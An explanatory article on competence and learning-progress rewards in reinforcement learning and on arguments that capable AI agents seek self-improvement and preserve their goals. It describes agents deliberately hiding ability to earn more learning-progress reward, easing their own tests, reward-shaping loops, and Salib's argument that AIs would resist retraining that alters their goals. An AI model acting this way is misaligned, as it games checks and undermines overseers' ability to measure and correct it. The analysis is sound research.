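# Learning-progress and goal-achievement rewards as built-in drives to self-improvement

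## Rewards for competence and the drive to improve oneself

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Engineers usually tie the score to a job they want done, such as winning a game or sorting parcels. Since the early 1990s, some researchers have instead tied it to the system's own learning. Some of them reward the system for reaching goals it sets itself, and others reward it for getting better at reaching them. They hoped that a robot practising without instructions could build up skills before anyone had a job for it, much as infants grasp, throw and bite whatever they come across.

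According to a separate argument, a capable agent with almost any goal will want to improve its own abilities, because better abilities help it achieve that goal. Both ideas give reason to expect machines that try to improve themselves, but for different reasons, and the two are easy to confuse without separate terms for them.

### A robot arm that sets itself targets

A robot arm sits on a table with a camera above it. Every so often, its software picks a position in the air and tries to move the fingertip there. No one has specified which positions are worth reaching.

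At each moment the software receives a description of the situation, called the *state*, which here consists of the joint angles and the position of the fingertip. It responds with an *action*, a small command to the motors. The rule that turns states into actions is the *policy*, and the software learns by changing it. After each action the software receives a number called the *reward*, which in this example is 1 when the fingertip arrives within a centimetre of the target and 0 otherwise. One complete attempt is an *episode*. The arm might get fifty actions per episode, and the episode ends early if it succeeds.

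The learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected *return*, which is the sum of rewards from now on. Most algorithms give later rewards less weight, multiplying each one by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

An example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies well to the arm. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away. This small difference always favours the more direct movement. If γ were 0, only the immediate reward would count, and the arm could never learn the early part of a long reach.

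If the arm had a single fixed target, its policy would need only the state as input. With thousands of possible targets, learning a separate policy for each would be impractical, so one policy takes the target as a second input. This *goal-conditioned policy*, usually written π(a | s, g), gives the probability of action a in state s with goal g. Practice at one target can carry over to nearby ones. *A survey on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2019) also describes a way to learn from failed attempts. If the arm aims at one point and ends up at another, the attempt is still an example of how to reach the second point. The algorithm can replace the original goal with the point the arm reached, recompute the reward and learn from the attempt as if it had been a success.

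*Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal as a compact description paired with a function that measures progress towards the goal. For the arm, the description is three coordinates and the function is the one-centimetre test. All the goals that an agent can set itself, together with their tests, make up its *goal space*. An agent's *competence* on a goal is how reliably it achieves that goal, usually measured as a success rate from 0 to 1. The arm may have a competence of 0.95 on a point just above its resting place and 0 on a point beyond its full extension.

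In reinforcement learning, the "agent" is only the component that learns from reward. The component that computes the reward can sit inside the same robot, as an animal's reward circuits sit inside its brain. Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, therefore argues that it is misleading to picture the reward as something the outside world hands over, like a food pellet, as newcomers often do. The reward is a number, and the learning algorithm works the same way whatever that number stands for. Engineers who want a machine that practises by itself can therefore keep the same kind of learner and change only how the reward is computed.

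### Rewards that come from the agent's own learning

An *intrinsic reward* is computed from the agent's own learning or behaviour rather than from success at a task someone assigned. For example, a robot arm receives an extrinsic reward for each cup it puts on a shelf in a spot the factory owner chose. It receives an intrinsic reward for reaching a position that its own software picked, even if the movement is the same.

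The term "intrinsic motivation" comes from psychology, and *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, by Oudeyer and Kaplan, warns roboticists against reading "intrinsic" as "internal". A child may do homework to escape punishment, because it will lead to a dream job, or because the problems are fun. The motivation to get the dream job is internal because it is the child's own, but it is also extrinsic because the homework is a means to something else. A robot's reward can also be internal without being intrinsic. An arm rewarded for keeping its motors cool computes the reward internally, but the reward depends on temperature, a quantity that an engineer chose for its meaning.

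Oudeyer and Kaplan follow the psychologist Daniel Berlyne in reserving "intrinsic" for rewards that come from comparing pieces of information, whatever the information is about. For the arm, this can mean comparing a predicted observation with the actual one, or a goal with the result. *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (2025) still describes intrinsic reward functions as independent of the task and of the meaning of the variables they compare. It also notes that much of the formal work assumes a reward function can adequately define every goal. This is a hypothesis about goals in general, and reaching a fixed target with a fingertip is about the easiest case for it.

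Oudeyer and Kaplan (2007), in *What is intrinsic motivation?*, had already proposed the division that most later surveys use. With *knowledge-based* rewards, which concern prediction, the arm's software predicts where the fingertip will be after a command, compares the prediction with the outcome, and computes a reward from the comparison, for example for surprise or for predictions that improve. *Competence-based* rewards concern control, so the software compares the target it set with where the fingertip ended up. A third class, based on patterns among sensor readings at a single moment, has nothing to do with improvement. Researchers often add knowledge-based rewards to an ordinary task in which success is rare, to keep the agent exploring until it succeeds. They tend to use competence-based rewards, as Colas and colleagues note, to build up repertoires of skills with no task in view.

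An agent can be good at predicting its surroundings without being able to control them, or the reverse. A robot arm might always predict correctly that a cup across the room will stay where it is, yet be unable to move it. An arm can also learn to hit its targets through Q-learning, an algorithm that directly estimates how good each action is, without ever predicting what its camera will show next. The argument about self-improvement mostly concerns an agent's ability to bring things about, so competence-based rewards fit it more closely than prediction-based ones.

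### From better predictions to better reaching

*Learning progress* is the change in competence on a goal, or a group of goals, between two measurements, so it is negative when the arm has got worse. The idea began with knowledge-based rewards. In 1990 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding a controller whenever its world model made a wrong prediction about the environment. As the model learned, the errors and the reward would shrink, and the controller would move on. The scheme fails in a world with real randomness, because a controller rewarded for errors will stay with the noisiest thing it can find, where the errors never stop.

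*Curious Model-Building Control Systems* (Schmidhuber, 1991) solved this problem a year later by adding a second module that estimates how reliable the model's predictions are, and rewarding the controller for changes in that estimate. The controller then gets no reward for noise in the long run, because predictions of noise don't improve. Schmidhuber tested the scheme in a simulated world with 100 states, where some of the environment's reactions were random and others fixed. Error on the fixed reactions fell up to ten times faster than under random exploration. The world was a toy and random exploration is a weak baseline, but the experiment showed that the controller could find the states where the model could still improve and concentrate on them. Schmidhuber has since likened such controllers to babies and scientists, who lose interest both in what they can already predict and in what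 they expect never to predict.

Improvement in prediction is hard to measure correctly. If a mobile robot only compares its recent prediction errors with slightly earlier ones, it can bump into walls at random, where its predictions are bad, then stop and stare at a blank wall, where they are excellent. The robot counts the drop in error as progress, though it has learned nothing. To avoid this, Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity*, had the robot divide its experience into regions of similar situations and measure progress only within each region.

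The experiment used a simulated two-wheeled robot in a room with a toy that responded to sounds. One range of sounds made the toy jump to the robot, another made it stand still, and a third made it wander at random. The robot had to predict its distance from the toy, without being told that there were three kinds of sound or how difficult each was. It first focused on the jumping toy, whose distance was easy to predict. Once those predictions stopped improving, it moved on to the stationary toy, where the distance depended on the robot's own wheel speeds. It spent as little time as possible on the wandering toy.

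To reward competence instead, one replaces the prediction error with the distance between a self-set goal and the result. The arm then earns reward according to how much closer it comes to a target than it did on earlier tries. The reward is high for a target at which the arm is bad but rapidly improving, and zero for targets that it always hits or can never hit. Oudeyer and Kaplan connected this with "flow", the psychologist Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi's term for the pleasure people take in activities that are neither too easy nor too hard, and noted that researchers had scarcely explored such rewards. *Active learning and artificial curiosity* describes a later form in which the learner uses its estimates of progress to choose its goals, so that it spends little time on trivial or unreachable ones. The arm would skip targets in the air above its resting place and those beyond its reach, and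 practise on the targets in between where it is currently improving.

### Final goals, instrumental goals and drives

An agent pursues a *final goal* for its own sake and an *instrumental goal* because it helps achieve another goal. Oudeyer and Kaplan give the example of someone who loves tennis, dislikes cycling and has to cycle to the court. Tennis is the final goal and cycling an instrumental one, so this person would stop cycling if the court moved next door.

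Self-improvement can be a goal in itself or a means to another goal. One robot arm might practise gripping because getting better is its goal. Another might practise because its job is to stack cups and its planning software calculates that practice will help it stack more. An observer who watched both for an afternoon might see no difference. The difference would show once further practice no longer increased the number of cups stacked, because only the first arm would still have a reason to practise.

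In the psychology of the 1940s, a "drive" meant a bodily deficit, such as hunger or pain, that an organism acts to reduce. Robert White objected in 1959 that exploration does not fit this definition, since an exploring animal is not responding to a disturbance in its body. Oudeyer and Kaplan nevertheless call their robot's curiosity a drive in the same sense as the maintenance of food level, except that the quantity to maintain is learning progress and the robot must keep it as high as possible. For a machine, the safest meaning of "drive" is a visible tendency to keep returning to a certain kind of activity when circumstances allow. This meaning describes behaviour and does not imply that the machine feels anything.

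Psychologists, too, infer motives from behaviour. Barto recounts an experiment in which rats learned to run down an alley for food. Hungry rats ran faster than fed ones. Rats that had trained hungry but were tested after eating slowed down at once, before they could learn that the food was now worth less to them. Since what they had learned was the same, their motivation must have changed. Engineers can also read a machine's reward function, but they still have to observe what the trained system tends to do, because the function only shows what was rewarded in training. A *self-improvement drive* is therefore a tendency to raise one's own capability, whether as a final or an instrumental goal.

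### Improving, earning reward for it, and aiming at it

Almost any system that learns becomes more capable as it trains, so improvement, however fast, is not evidence of a drive to improve. Suppose a robot arm receives a reward of 1 each time it touches a single target. Over several thousand episodes, its success rate may rise from nearly 0 to nearly 1, but it is rewarded only for touching the target, not for getting better at it. An arm that was perfect from the start would have earned more reward.

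A system can be rewarded for getting better at a task. If a robot arm's reward is its learning progress, an arm that was perfect from the first day receives nothing. A *competence reward* belongs to the same competence-based family, but it is given at every success, including success at a goal already mastered. Even when the reward is for learning progress, the arm may have little chance to act on the incentive to improve. If a random-number generator picks its targets, the reward still tracks improvement, but the arm cannot choose what it practises.

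A system may also act in order to improve, choosing actions because of the improvement it predicts. The robot with the noisy toy did this. At each step it listed possible actions, estimated the learning progress each would bring and took the one with the highest estimate, except for one action in ten, which it chose at random. The robot improved, earned reward for improving and aimed at improving, which is probably why the three are so easy to confuse.

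A reward for improvement and a drive to improve can occur separately. The cup-stacking arm that schedules an hour of grip practice aims to improve, although it is rewarded only for stacking cups. Conversely, a reward for learning progress might produce only a habit, such as a preference for targets at middling distances. If engineers then switched off the arm's learning, making improvement impossible, it might keep choosing those targets, and an observer would see what looked like diligent practice.

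It is an open question whether systems rewarded for improving will act to improve further, and whether they will continue past the point where the benefit to their assigned tasks justifies the resources used. Capability beyond that point is *surplus capability*. For example, a robot arm that puts cups on a shelf may need centimetre accuracy at a dozen positions. If it practises overnight to reach an accuracy of a tenth of a millimetre across the entire room, most of the improvement is surplus. An agent that improves only to handle the cups better has a reason to stop well before this. A reward for learning progress does not depend on the cups, but it falls to zero once the arm has mastered every position it can reach.

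## Why a capable agent might seek to improve itself, and when it would stop

The arm that practises its grip in order to stack more cups is a small example of a general argument by Omohundro (2008). The argument starts from a system that foresees the consequences of its actions and takes those it expects to serve its goals best. Such a system could change its own software or hardware. Many changes would damage it, but some would make it more effective for the rest of its existence, which can be a very large benefit. The system therefore has a strong reason to look for these improvements and, if it understands itself poorly, to study itself first. Omohundro concludes that almost all AIs will have a drive to improve themselves, meaning a tendency that is present unless designers explicitly counteract it.

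The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its usual name, the *instrumental convergence thesis*, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The thesis is that certain things would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. His list includes cognitive enhancement, self-preservation, stable goals, better technology and more resources. By intelligence Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, so a more intelligent agent will choose better means to whatever it is after. He dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and people can do something for its results without having an urge to do it, as when they file tax returns to avoid trouble.

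The argument applies even to an agent that gets no reward for learning, such as one whose only goal is to count grains of sand. But the agent must have a way to improve, the benefits must outweigh the drawbacks, and its goals must stay the same, since otherwise the improved agent would use its new abilities for something else. A few goals also rule out improvement directly, such as the goal of being as unintelligent as possible, which the LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions.

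### What the theorems prove

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, turned part of the argument into mathematics. Their agent acts in a universe divided into regions. At each step it divides a pool of resources among the regions, and the resources it puts into a region determine what it can do there. Its actions change the region and may use up resources or produce new ones. The agent maximises its utility, which is the sum of the values it gives to the final states of the n regions:

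U = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Suppose the agent's utility is the same whatever happens in one region. A "cheap lunch" is a series of actions in that region that returns any resources it uses and produces new ones, as solar panels eventually return the energy it took to make them. If the new resources let the agent do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal strategy includes taking resources from the region, because any strategy that leaves the region alone does worse than the same strategy with the cheap lunch added and the new resources used elsewhere. The result still holds if the agent cares somewhat about the region, as long as the gain elsewhere exceeds the most it could lose there.

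Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with a toy universe of 0s and 1s. The agent can burn a bit to gain a unit of energy and spend a unit of energy to flip another bit. If it values 1s in every region except one, and the other regions start with enough 0s to flip, it burns all or all but one of the bits in the region where it doesn't value 1s.

These theorems support the claim about resources much better than the claim about self-improvement. The agent in the model already finds the best possible strategy, so its reasoning cannot improve. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that they can represent "intelligence enhancement" only crudely, such as by letting an agent act only once every hundred turns until it acquires a resource that lets it act more often. They suggest that a model of agents with limited reasoning might reveal incentives to acquire computing power or to become more rational.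 Two simplifications also favour acquisition. A cheap lunch by definition causes no permanent loss of resources, and only the final state counts, so the agent is not penalised for delay.

### Whether improvement is available and worth its cost

A robot arm cannot improve with practice if its engineers have switched off its learning. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a recent restatement of the classic view, treats such limits as temporary. AIs might one day understand and edit their own weights, the numbers that training adjusts, or design a successor that is easier to understand. It concludes, "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will."

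In *Instrumental divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow (2024) disputes the inference that an agent will improve itself because it can. He distinguishes between what would be valuable to have and what it is rational to pursue. A billion dollars would help him achieve many aims, but the time needed to earn it is worth more to him than the money. Similarly, it would be irrational for an AI whose only goal is to fetch a quart of milk as soon as possible to stop and enhance its mind on the way, because that would delay the milk.

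Bostrom allows for such cases in his notes. In formal models, the value of a piece of information is the expected result of the best decision with it minus that of the best decision without it. Bostrom points out that information is therefore worth nothing to an agent if it never changes a decision. He also says that even a superintelligence with no rivals might leave a technology undeveloped. It might foresee no use for the technology, development might take too many resources, or it might discount the future so heavily that the investment is not worthwhile.

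Omohundro's argument relies on lasting benefits, so whether an agent should improve itself depends heavily on how much it discounts future reward. Suppose an improvement reduces reward by 10 now but adds 1 at every step, starting immediately. With a discount factor γ, the added reward has a discounted total of 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 if γ is 0.99 but only 5 if γ is 0.8, so only the more patient agent should make the improvement.

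Gallow also asks whether "almost any goal" favours improvement, by imagining a superintelligent agent whose desires are drawn at random. Each possible world gets a number for how well it would satisfy the agent. The numbers are drawn independently, with the same average for every world, and high and low values are equally likely. The agent is then as likely to prefer one act as any other when comparing two.

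With three or more acts, a bias appears. The expected utility of an act A is

EU(A) = Σ D(W) · P_A(W)

where D(W) is how much the agent desires world W and P_A(W) is the probability of W if the agent does A. If the desires follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, then EU(A) varies from draw to draw with standard deviation σ√(Σ P_A(W)²). The square root is 1 for an act with a certain outcome, and 0.5 for an act that could lead to any of four worlds with equal probability. Because its expected utility varies more, the predictable act is more often the best of the lot, and also more often the worst. An agent cannot easily foresee what it will choose once it is more intelligent, so this bias works, if anything, against cognitive enhancement.

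Gallow finds two other biases, one towards keeping one's desires and one towards acts that leave more choices open later. Defenders of the instrumental argument can appeal to the second, since greater ability often means more options. Answering comments on a draft, Gallow agreed that this bias favours plans which seek power, but added that such plans are also less predictable, which counts against them, and that he had no idea which effect would be stronger in a particular decision. The case for enhancement is therefore undecided for agents with random desires. Trained systems are different, since an agent trained for a task is more likely to want to do that task. Gallow considers this a fair point and sets it aside only for the sake of argument. If a robot arm values stacked cups, however they came to be stacked, more skill will help it, and whether it should practise depends on what it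 would have to give up to do so.

### Whether the improved agent keeps its goals

An agent is more likely to achieve its present goals if it still has them in the future, so Bostrom expects agents to resist changes to their final goals. He allows some exceptions. For example, an agent might make keeping its promises a final goal so that others will trust it.

The legal scholar Peter Salib uses this reasoning in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) to argue that an AI has good reason not to build a more capable one. People worry about highly capable AIs because nobody knows how to give them the right goals, and an AI that builds a more capable AI has the same problem. When Salib writes that AIs would "fear" improvement, he means only that they would act as if they feared it.

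Suppose an AI that makes paper clips builds a better version of itself. If it copies over an objective that counts only the paper clips a machine makes itself, the new version will compete with it for resources. It could instead train the new version on the same objective, with one shared score. That can fail because of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system learns to pursue something that merely accompanied success in training. Salib cites an agent that researchers rewarded for opening chests in a simulated world where keys were scarcer than chests. In a new world with twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest. Similarly, the first paper-clip AI might have learned to value bending metal, and the second might learn to value casting it. The first cannot copy its learned goal into the second, because no one knows how to find that goal among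 billions of parameters.

Whether an AI would hold back depends on the order in which it acquires three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and *aligning* an improved version, which means giving it the original's goals. Salib considers all six possible orders. He expects recognition to come first, because an AI must understand that it has goals before it can deliberately get better at achieving them. Alignment would probably come last, he thinks, because few of the many ways to build a more capable system would preserve the right goals. He therefore predicts that progress will level off at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way", until someone solves alignment. He suggests that AIs might avoid an arms race among themselves by showing one another their code.

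The argument is strongest against retraining, which can change a system's goals along with its abilities. Critics reply that running faster or on more processors poses little risk to an AI's goals, and that an AI with a simple goal might find improvements it can prove safe. The Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is an improvement, takes this second approach. Salib answers that copies of an AI with a self-centred goal would compete with one another and that a much faster AI might develop new priorities, but he grants that better hardware carries relatively little risk. Other critics object that an AI modifying itself has no separate successor to fear. Salib replies that the modified AI might still have different goals, and would then not want to change back.

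This danger is small for the robot arm. Its software stores the target separately from the policy, so practice changes how the arm moves but not the target. Even if an AI is reluctant to improve itself, its developers could still push its capabilities past the human level, as Salib acknowledges.

Bostrom and Salib both assume that a rational agent has reason to protect its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler deny this in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They argue that an agent that gives up a goal no longer has that goal, so it is not failing to take the means to it. If they are right, an AI could rationally accept an improvement that would change its goals, and Salib's argument is much weaker. In a LessWrong discussion of the paper, one commenter replied that developers will probably build AIs that judge all future states by their present values, and so would count a change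 of goals as a loss. On this reply, AIs would preserve their goals because of how developers build them, and rationality alone would not guarantee it.

### A model of the stopping point

If an agent can improve itself safely, how far will it go? The following model is invented purely for illustration, and its numbers come from no real system. Let c be the agent's capability, and let the probability that it succeeds at its assigned task be

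p(c) = 1 − e^(−c)

At c = 0 the agent always fails. It succeeds 63% of the time at c = 1 and 86% of the time at c = 2, so each unit of capability adds less than the one before. Success is worth 10, and each unit of capability costs 1. A purely instrumental agent, which values capability only for the task, maximises

10(1 − e^(−c)) − c

At capability c, improving further gains the agent 10e^(−c) per unit of capability but takes away 1 per unit. The agent should keep improving while the gain exceeds the loss and stop when they are equal, at c = ln 10, or about 2.30, where it succeeds 90% of the time. Raising its success rate to 95% would gain another 0.5 but take away about 0.69.

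Any capability beyond this stopping point is surplus, and the amount of surplus depends on the task as well as the agent. If success were worth 20, the stopping point would move to ln 20, and some capability that used to be surplus would be worth acquiring.

If the agent receives a final reward of b for each unit of capability, in addition to the task reward, it stops improving itself at c = ln(10/(1 − b)), as long as b is less than 1.

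| Final reward per unit (b) | Stops at | Task success | Surplus capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.30 | 90% | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 95% | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 4.61 | 99% | 2.30 |
| 1 or more | never | approaches 100% | grows without limit |

When b = 1, the final reward covers the whole cost of improving, so even a tiny gain in the task is enough for the agent to continue. When b is above 1, the agent would keep improving even without a task. An agent with only an instrumental drive stops when the gain in the task no longer covers the cost, but a final drive keeps it improving until that gain and the final reward together fall short of the cost. If the final reward runs out, for instance once the agent has mastered every goal available to it, the agent would again have a stopping point.

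The instrumental agent stops only because gaining capability has drawbacks for it. Without them, 10e^(−c) would always be worth having, and this agent would never stop either. Bostrom describes an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use spare resources to check that there are 32, then check again, and acquire more resources for further checks. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the agent has no better use for the resources. The agent weighs only the drawbacks included in its own calculation, and these may differ from the ones its owner cares about. If a robot's reward ignores electricity and computing time, even a purely instrumental robot can build up more capability than its owner thinks is worthwhile.

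When capability takes a lot of resources to maintain, an agent may have reason to reduce it. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Bostrom uses it as an example of a creature that has less need for complex information processing once it has settled.

The model leaves out the risk of self-modification, which would lower the stopping point. If each unit of capability carried about a 10% chance of corrupting the agent's goal, multiplying the task's expected value by e^(−0.1c), the instrumental agent would stop at about 1.62. The model also leaves out rivals, whose presence could justify more capability than the task alone would.

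It also assumes that the agent knows which task it will face. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that the agent will later face a second task that is worth 1,000 and uses the same capability. The expected value at stake rises from 10 to 110, and the instrumental agent keeps improving to ln 110, or about 4.70. An observer who knew only about the first task would count the extra 2.40 units as surplus, although the agent acquired them for purely instrumental reasons.

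## Rewarding competence compared with rewarding progress

An agent rewarded for capability as an end in itself can keep improving after the benefit to its task no longer justifies the effort. How long it does so depends on whether the reward runs out. An agent can receive a competence reward for as long as it uses a skill, but it receives a learning-progress reward only while the skill is changing.

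### What the agent earns

Let C(t) be a robot arm's competence on one goal at measurement t. If the arm receives 1 for each success and 0 for each failure, its average reward per attempt is its success rate. The rewards are therefore:

- competence reward: C(t)
- signed LP: C(t + 1) − C(t)
- absolute LP: |C(t + 1) − C(t)|

*Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning* (Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer, 2017) describes learning progress as the time derivative of competence. On a graph of competence against practice time, the competence reward is the height of the curve and the learning-progress reward is its slope.

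Suppose the arm makes one attempt at each of five measurements, and its competence at them is 0.2, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 0.9. These competence values are invented, and the totals follow from the definitions.

| Measurement | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected competence reward | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 3.3 |
| Signed LP since the last measurement | none | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.7 |

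If the arm made ten more attempts at 0.9, its total competence reward would rise to 12.3, while its total LP would stay at 0.7.

The LP total is the final competence minus the initial one, 0.9 − 0.2. This is true of any sequence, because each measurement in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

(C(1) − C(0)) + (C(2) − C(1)) + … + (C(T) − C(T − 1)) = C(T) − C(0)

Without discounting, signed learning progress on one goal adds up to at most 1, which the arm earns by going from constant failure to constant success. On twenty goals the total is at most 20, however long the arm practises, whereas the total from a competence reward has no limit.

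### A mastered goal or a new one

With only one goal, the two rewards are closer than the table suggests. For an agent that discounts future reward by γ and goes on learning forever, a little algebra gives

Σ γᵗ [C(t + 1) − C(t)] = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ C(t + 1) − C(0)

The left side is the agent's discounted LP. The right side is its discounted competence from the second measurement on, multiplied by a constant, minus its starting competence, which it cannot change. The way of learning that earns the most LP therefore also earns the most competence reward. An agent rewarded for a high success rate over the rest of its existence benefits from raising that rate quickly.

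When the agent can choose between goals, competence and progress rewards can favour different ones. Suppose the arm has a competence of 0.95 on a target just above its resting place and 0.1 on a target near the edge of its reach. Each session of practice on the far target adds 0.1, up to a limit of 0.9. Over ten sessions, with one attempt counted in each, the arm earns 9.5 in competence reward by repeating the easy target and only 5.4 by practising the far one. More sessions would not reverse this, because even after mastering the far target the arm would hit it less often than the easy one. Signed LP favours the far target, which earns the arm 0.8, while the easy target earns it nothing.

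A competence reward can still justify learning a new goal if the agent will eventually achieve it more reliably than its current one. If the arm could reach a competence of 1 on the far target, it would give up 4.05 in reward while learning and then gain 0.05 per session, so it would break even after another 81 sessions. This is a weak incentive, and discounting makes it weaker. An agent that chooses its own goals under a competence reward will tend to practise the skills it already has, starting with the easiest. To build up a repertoire, it must have its goals set by something else, such as a random draw or a separate rule that favours goals of intermediate difficulty.

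An agent rewarded for learning progress (LP), by contrast, gets no reward for practising goals it has already mastered, so it moves on to goals where it is still improving. Forestier and colleagues illustrate this with imaginary learning curves for three problems, on which competence rises at different speeds and then levels off. The agent first practises the problem on which it improves fastest, shifts to the next fastest as its progress slows, and then moves to the slowest.

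According to *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements*, computational models of competence-based motivation generate high motivation either when the probability of success is low or while it is increasing. The first kind rewards neither the level of competence nor its growth. Like the second kind, it steers an agent away from mastered goals, but it also steers the agent towards impossible ones. For example, an arm motivated by low success would keep reaching for targets on the other side of the room.

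Of these rewards, signed LP best fits the idea of a built-in drive to self-improvement. A competence reward looks more like a drive to succeed, which an agent can satisfy by choosing easy goals. But the drive signed LP provides depends on how the software measures progress.

### Losing a skill and learning it again

An arm whose competence on a target falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and then recovers has gained nothing overall, but some versions of learning progress reward it.

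| Reward | Fall to 0.5 | Recovery to 0.9 | Each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed LP | −0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LP with losses ignored | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Absolute LP | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

After ten rounds, the arm has earned 8 in absolute LP, eight times what it could earn by mastering a target from scratch and never getting worse at it. In principle, then, absolute LP gives an agent a reason to forget skills and relearn them, because it rewards both the forgetting and the relearning. Signed LP removes this incentive. With discounting, each round has a slightly negative return under signed LP, because the loss comes first and the recovery is discounted more.

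This protection fails if the software doesn't measure some of the losses. Suppose it measures progress only from the start to the end of each practice session. The arm raises its competence on target A from 0.5 to 0.9, then practises target B and forgets enough about A to fall back to 0.5. When it practises A again and returns to 0.9, it earns another 0.4. The software uses signed LP, but the fall happened between sessions on A, so the effect is the same as ignoring losses.

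Signed LP also rewards an agent for hiding its initial ability. If an arm with a true competence of 0.6 deliberately misses so often that its first measurement is 0.2, and later performs at 0.9, it earns 0.7 instead of 0.3. The extra reward is at most the amount of competence hidden, and the arm cannot repeat the gain without first taking an equal loss. An agent that designs its own tests could get a similar benefit by making the later test easier, for instance by counting anything within five centimetres of the target as a hit. A competence reward also encourages easier tests, but it gives no reason to hide ability, since every deliberate miss lowers the agent's reward.

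Chance causes a further problem for absolute LP. Suppose a fan blows on the arm so unpredictably that it hits a certain target half the time and will never do better. If the software estimates competence from ten attempts at a time, two successive estimates will differ by about 0.18 on average, by chance alone. In signed LP, these gains and losses cancel out over time. Absolute LP adds them up, so the arm seems to make steady progress on a target where it learns nothing. Using 100 attempts per estimate reduces the average difference to about 0.06, but the estimates then respond more slowly when competence really changes.

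Designers accept these drawbacks because agents can lose skills they have learned. Training a neural network on one goal can damage its performance on another, and a robot's skills can also deteriorate when its surroundings change. Colas and colleagues explain that absolute learning progress lets agents return to goals on which their performance has dropped. A fall in performance from 0.9 to 0.5 signals that the goal needs attention, just as a rise signals that practice is working.

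Signed LP can lead a robot to neglect a skill that is getting worse, as the rule used in Forestier and colleagues' robot shows. The robot was a humanoid with a working left arm and two joysticks in front of it, and its goals were movements of its hand, the joysticks and other objects. To estimate progress, the software compared how close an attempt came to its goal with how close the robot had come on the most similar earlier occasion. It kept a running average for each object. In 80% of its choices, it favoured objects with higher average progress and never chose one whose average was zero or negative. In the other 20%, it chose at random. A robot using this rule would return to a deteriorating skill only through the random choices, until practice had made the average positive again.

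One method that Colas and colleagues describe combines absolute LP with the failure rate:

value of a goal = (1 − success rate) × absolute LP

With an absolute LP of 0.1, a goal has a value of 0.08 if the agent succeeds 20% of the time and 0.01 if it succeeds 90% of the time. The goal whose success rate fell from 0.9 to 0.5 would have a value of 0.2, so the agent would still detect the forgetting. The formula reduces the reward for small fluctuations near mastery, but an agent could still earn reward from large drops in competence.

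### Reward shaping

Rewards for physical progress can have the same problem as LP rewards that ignore losses, as engineers found in the 1990s. When success is rare, engineers often add smaller rewards to guide a learner towards it, a practice known as *reward shaping*. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), quoted in Klassen's (2016) slides on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, wanted an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

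In a simpler example from Klassen, each step loses 1 point, reaching the goal earns 100, and each step toward the goal earns a bonus of 3. A step forward then gains 2 points overall and a step back loses 1, so the agent gains 1 point each time it goes forward and back. Without discounting, it can earn more by repeating this forever than by reaching the goal. If a step back also loses the 3-point bonus, going forward and back loses 2 points, as it would without bonuses.

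Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in the original *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, turned this remedy into a theorem. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*, which can be any estimate of how desirable the state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng, Harada and Russell proved that this extra reward never changes which policies are optimal. Let Q(s, a) be the best return the agent can expect after taking action a in state s. With the extra reward, this becomes Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Since Φ(s) is the same for every action available in that state, the best action doesn't change. They also proved the converse, that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, may make a worse policy optimal unless the designer knows more about the environment.

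Potential-based rewards can still make learning substantially faster, as Ng, Harada and Russell found. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* explains the speedup by proving that a learner with these rewards makes the same updates as one that starts with the potentials added to its initial Q-value estimates. How much the rewards help depends on the learner's initial estimates and on the task reward (Müller and Kudenko, 2025).

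*Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* draws a distinction that closely resembles the one between competence and progress. A direct shaping reward depends on the current value of Φ, while a potential-based reward depends on how much Φ improves. If Φ is the agent's competence, the direct reward is a competence reward and, without discounting, the potential-based reward is signed LP. Adding signed LP to a task is guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged only if two further conditions hold, one about the state and one about how the rewards add up.

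### When the learner is part of the state

In the theorem, the potential is a function of the environment's state. The robot arm's joint angles and fingertip position do not show how skilled it is, since a novice and an expert can be in the same position. The same successful reach can bring a large learning-progress reward early in training and none later. Aubret and colleagues observe that an extrinsic reward, by contrast, comes from a fixed function that does not depend on the agent's past experience.

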